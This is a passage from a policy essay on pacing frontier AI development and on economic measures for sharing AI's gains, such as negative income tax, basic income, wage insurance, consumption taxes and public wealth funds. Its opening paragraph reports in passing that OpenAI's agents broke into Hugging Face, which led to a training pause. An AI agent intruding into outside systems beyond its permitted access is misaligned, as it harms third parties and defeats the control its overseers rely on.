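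The employees want government involved because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. OpenAI did pause its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt.

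In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree on a joint pacing framework immediately rather than wait for the federal government. This would be quicker than passing a federal law. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so the companies might need the government's permission anyway.

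In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. When a company had a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

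The waiting period usefully slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company normally takes 180 days to build each new model and makes no progress during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut its pace to between 67% and 75% of what it would be without the wait. If AI-run research shortened the process to 30 days, the same wait would cut the pace to between 25% and 33%. A government would not have to predict the acceleration for the rule to work. However, a "much stronger" model would be hard to define, since a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

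**Capability limits.** On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

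perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Similarly, when some countries taxed cars by engine size, manufacturers fitted turbochargers to small engines. A limit based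 on several tests, some of them secret, would be harder to get around.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
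| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and models could be far more capable by then. Its liability rule would probably stay useful the longest.

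A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. It would do the most to prevent a catastrophe, but it would have the highest regret if AI turned out to be manageable, because people would needlessly go without AI's benefits.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping rules in its own favour, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit. If testing and inspection cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a rival that earned $100 million. A waiting period for everyone would also tend to keep companies in their current order, since a company two months behind the leader would still be two months behind afterwards.

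The reply is that the plan would bind Anthropic first. Officials could block the company's training runs, and outside evaluators would work in its offices. Incumbents seeking protection rarely ask for such measures. Small companies would avoid most of the cost if the rules covered only frontier models.

Lawmakers can do much to limit regulatory capture through the details of the rules. They could exempt companies well behind the frontier from the waiting period so they could catch up, and set inspection fees in proportion to revenue. Both changes would make the accusation of capture less plausible. But the exemption would also bring more companies to the frontier at the same time, which might make a race harder to control.

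### Policies on sharing the gains

Measures for sharing the gains from AI differ in how much they cost if those gains turn out to be small.

| Measure | What starts it | Who pays | If AI's effects stay small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | A household's income falls below a set level | Taxpayers | It mainly helps people who are already poor |
| Universal basic income | The date set in the law | Taxpayers, or owners of AI | It costs as much as if the effects were large |
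| Wage or transition insurance | A worker loses a job | Taxpayers or employers | Few people claim |
| Consumption tax with equal payments | The date set in the law | Households, in proportion to spending | It works as an ordinary tax |
| Automation tax | A firm replaces workers with machines | The firm | It raises little and may block useful investment |
| Public wealth fund | The fund earns a return | Taxpayers or AI companies | It earns ordinary returns, or loses money on overpriced AI shares |
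| Public jobs | Unemployment passes a set level | Taxpayers | Few people need the jobs |

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google DeepMind's policy institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven such policies. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare, agency and democratic power, by its feasibility, and by how well it would hold up across scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 policies at several levels of disruption and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. AI agents carried out that assessment, so its rankings are weaker evidence than trials of the policies would be.

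**Negative income tax and basic income.** A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment as they earn more. For example, with a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned,

payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

Someone with no earnings would receive $12,000, someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and nobody earning over $24,000 would receive anything. If AI put millions out of work, total payments would grow without a new law, so the policy doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. But it protects people from poverty rather than from large losses of income, so an analyst whose salary fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would get nothing.

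American governments tested negative income taxes on thousands of families between 1968 and 1982. The economist Philip Robins concluded in a 1985 review that husbands worked about two weeks less a year on average, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. This reduction in work is a moderate drawback when employers need workers and hardly matters when they don't.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Replacing existing benefits with it would also move money away from poor, elderly and disabled people, who receive most of those benefits now.

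Profits from AI could eventually pay for a smaller basic income. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) models an economy in which AI creates no new jobs. AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund payments worth 11% of GDP, or roughly $10,000 a year for each American, without new taxes. If AI never became that productive, a government that had promised the money would have to raise other taxes or break the promise.

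The payment also has to keep up with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed sum soon becomes irrelevant when the economy grows, and suggests linking it to output or to the total stock of capital. If output grew 15% a year, as it does by 2030 in the extreme scenario, a fixed payment would halve relative to output in five years.

**Wage and transition insurance.** Wage insurance helps the analyst whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 and whom a negative income tax would miss. If it covers half the loss, the analyst receives $15,000 a year for a limited time. The American scheme for older workers who lost their jobs to trade roughly paid for itself, but Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The Canadian trial in the 1990s offered to cover 75% of lost earnings for up to two years, but it hardly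 changed how soon people found work.

Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insurance for AI-driven disruption. The cost depends mainly on how many people need it. If a million workers each took a job that paid $15,000 less, covering half the difference would cost $7.5 billion a year. With ten million workers, it would cost $75 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. Cognitive workers lose 9% of GDP in the extreme scenario, so insurance at this level is cheap partly because it leaves most of the loss uncovered.

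Wage insurance would also miss many of the young people whom American employers are no longer hiring, because someone who has never had a job has no earlier wage to insure. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new workers who cannot find a job after a documented search, but only once unemployment approaches 10%. If the ADP payroll data are right, some of these workers already need help.

American employers fund ordinary unemployment insurance through a payroll tax. Funding AI insurance the same way would make people more expensive to employ just as firms were deciding whether to replace them with AI.

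**Taxing consumption, capital, compute and tokens.** Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If the labour share falls, that revenue shrinks just as more people need support. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend changing taxes in two stages.

In the first stage, labour matters less but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption at this stage. A steady consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a tax on existing wealth, because people eventually spend both. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it doesn't discourage investment.

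On its own, a consumption tax takes the largest share of income from the poor, because they spend nearly all of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone. Suppose the government taxes household spending at 20% and gives each household $10,000. A household that spends $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and gains $6,000 overall, while one that spends $200,000 pays $40,000 and loses $30,000.

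They would also allow taxes on *tokens*, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write, but only when the final customer is a household. If a law firm paid a token tax, it would use less AI even where AI saved the most work, and its clients would pay more.

Taxes on compute and robots belong in the second stage, when AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Introducing them earlier would discourage investment that still benefits people. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax rate to deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. A 4% tax on $100 trillion of AI capital would raise $4 trillion a year.

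Rent is an exception, because taxing it doesn't discourage useful work. If a chip company would make the same chips for half the profit, the government can tax away the other half and the company will still make them. But high profits may also be the reward for a risky investment, and tax officials struggle to tell that reward from rent.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for taxing automation much sooner. When a firm replaces workers, it keeps the savings but shares the cost of their lost spending with every other firm. Suppose automating one job saves a firm $20,000, and the lost spending costs it and nine similar firms $30,000 in total. The firm that automates loses only $3,000 of that, so it gains $17,000. If all ten automate one job, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. A tax of $27,000 per automated job would charge each firm for the loss it causes the other nine. In the model, retraining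 workers and giving them company shares help only partly, and neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income changes firms' decisions to automate.

That argument holds only if total spending falls. If shareholders spend or invest the money their firms save, other firms may lose little, and the tax would mostly prevent useful automation. This makes an automation tax much less robust than a consumption tax.

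Faster growth would help governments pay for these policies, but probably not enough. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, American federal debt in 30 years would be lower than official projections by 39% of GDP. It would still rise from 101% to about 136% of GDP. This estimate also assumes that much of public spending grows more slowly than the rest of the economy, which voters have not usually allowed.

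**Public wealth funds.** OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how much AI companies would contribute.

Alaska has a similar scheme. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work. The dividend may be too small to show what an income large enough to live on would do.

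Size is the main problem for a national fund. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need about $8.5 trillion to give every American $1,000 a year. Giving everyone $15,000 a year would require about $128 trillion, more than twice the value of all the shares and funds that American households own. A 5% stake in Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would be worth $75 billion, enough for a single payment of about $220 to each American.

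Dynan and colleagues list other choices that would affect who gains. A fund that borrowed to buy shares would be betting with taxpayers' money. A fund that bought only listed shares might miss most of the growth, but one that invested in private companies would be harder to run and have some embarrassing failures. Taxing only AI companies to pay for the fund would require defining an AI company. They also say a fund has an advantage over taxes, because companies work hard to reduce their tax bills but want to increase what their shareholders receive.

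**Jobs instead of dividends.** Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects that dividends and basic incomes help people cope with permanent joblessness instead of preventing it. Sperling, who ran economic policy in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks full employment should be the goal. Dynan and colleagues note that two American job programmes of the 1930s each employed about three million people, when the labour force was about 50 million. Construction now requires more skill and machinery, so they suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead.

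Creating public jobs works well in a temporary slump and in a future where people want human carers, but badly if machines become better at most kinds of care and the government has to keep inventing work. Anthropic similarly warns that some of its own proposals for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to employment.

### Preparing early and building resilience

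MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for a very fast transition even though it may not happen, because they argue that some opportunities will close early. Countries may be willing to agree on how to share power or resources while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but once there is a likely winner, it has much less reason to agree. Waiting for proof that the transition will be fast would therefore rule out such agreements.

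Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. Their suggestions include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and strengthening defences outside the AI companies, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws. They favour policies that people with different beliefs about AI would all consider harmless at worst, an approach close to robust decision-making. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, because that concentrates power and leaves society dependent on the restrictions never failing.

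The two approaches overlap more than their supporters' rhetoric suggests. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have mostly sought measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on jobs. He now considers these measures insufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and better data.

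They differ most over irreversible harms. A bank can recover from a cyberattack if it has backups, but a country may not recover from a coup by whoever controls the most capable AI. Resilience is the better general policy because it helps in nearly every future, including ones where AI changes little. It needs to be combined with a few early commitments on power and ownership, where a mistake could be permanent.

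*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. That is right for measures that cost little when losses are small, such as insurance, better payment systems and automatic triggers. But it is a poor argument for starting a full basic income now, because officials will know more in two years and by waiting can avoid an expensive programme that nobody needs.

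### Who can block these policies

Congress may find it easier to tax AI than to regulate it. Taxes and benefits can often pass the Senate with a simple majority through the budget process, while a bill creating a regulator or waiting period would usually need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a later majority can repeal a tax just as easily, and a federal wealth tax would also face a constitutional challenge.

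How well a policy works also depends on what happens in other countries. A waiting period for American companies would not slow Chinese ones, and it would have less effect if the Chinese companies caught up. Companies can also avoid taxes on capital by investing in other countries. A consumption tax is harder to avoid because governments collect it where the customers are, which is another reason to consider it one of the more robust options.

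AI companies could block many of these measures by lobbying, though several have proposed measures that would cost them money. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution offered by the companies cannot work, because the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract. Germany's experience in the 1880s partly contradicts this. Otto von Bismarck introduced public health insurance and pensions from above, but partly to weaken a growing socialist movement. Similarly, offers from AI companies are more likely to last if voters can insist on them.

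That position could weaken if people's labour loses most of its value. Epoch AI describes one proposed safeguard, which would give everyone a share of the capital itself and "kill switches" to turn off some of the machines. The switches would give owners a reason to keep their promises, but they would also let hackers, foreign governments and small groups of angry people damage the economy.

Legal protection has helped Alaska's fund survive for half a century, because politicians cannot spend its principal without changing the constitution. The dividend has no such protection. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature must approve the money annually. A national fund would need to legally protect the payments as well as the investments.

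Public ownership also becomes more expensive and politically harder to achieve as AI companies grow. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, a 5% stake would have cost $19 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would cost $75 billion. Shareholders who gained from that growth would also have more money to spend opposing a law that required the company to give the stake away.
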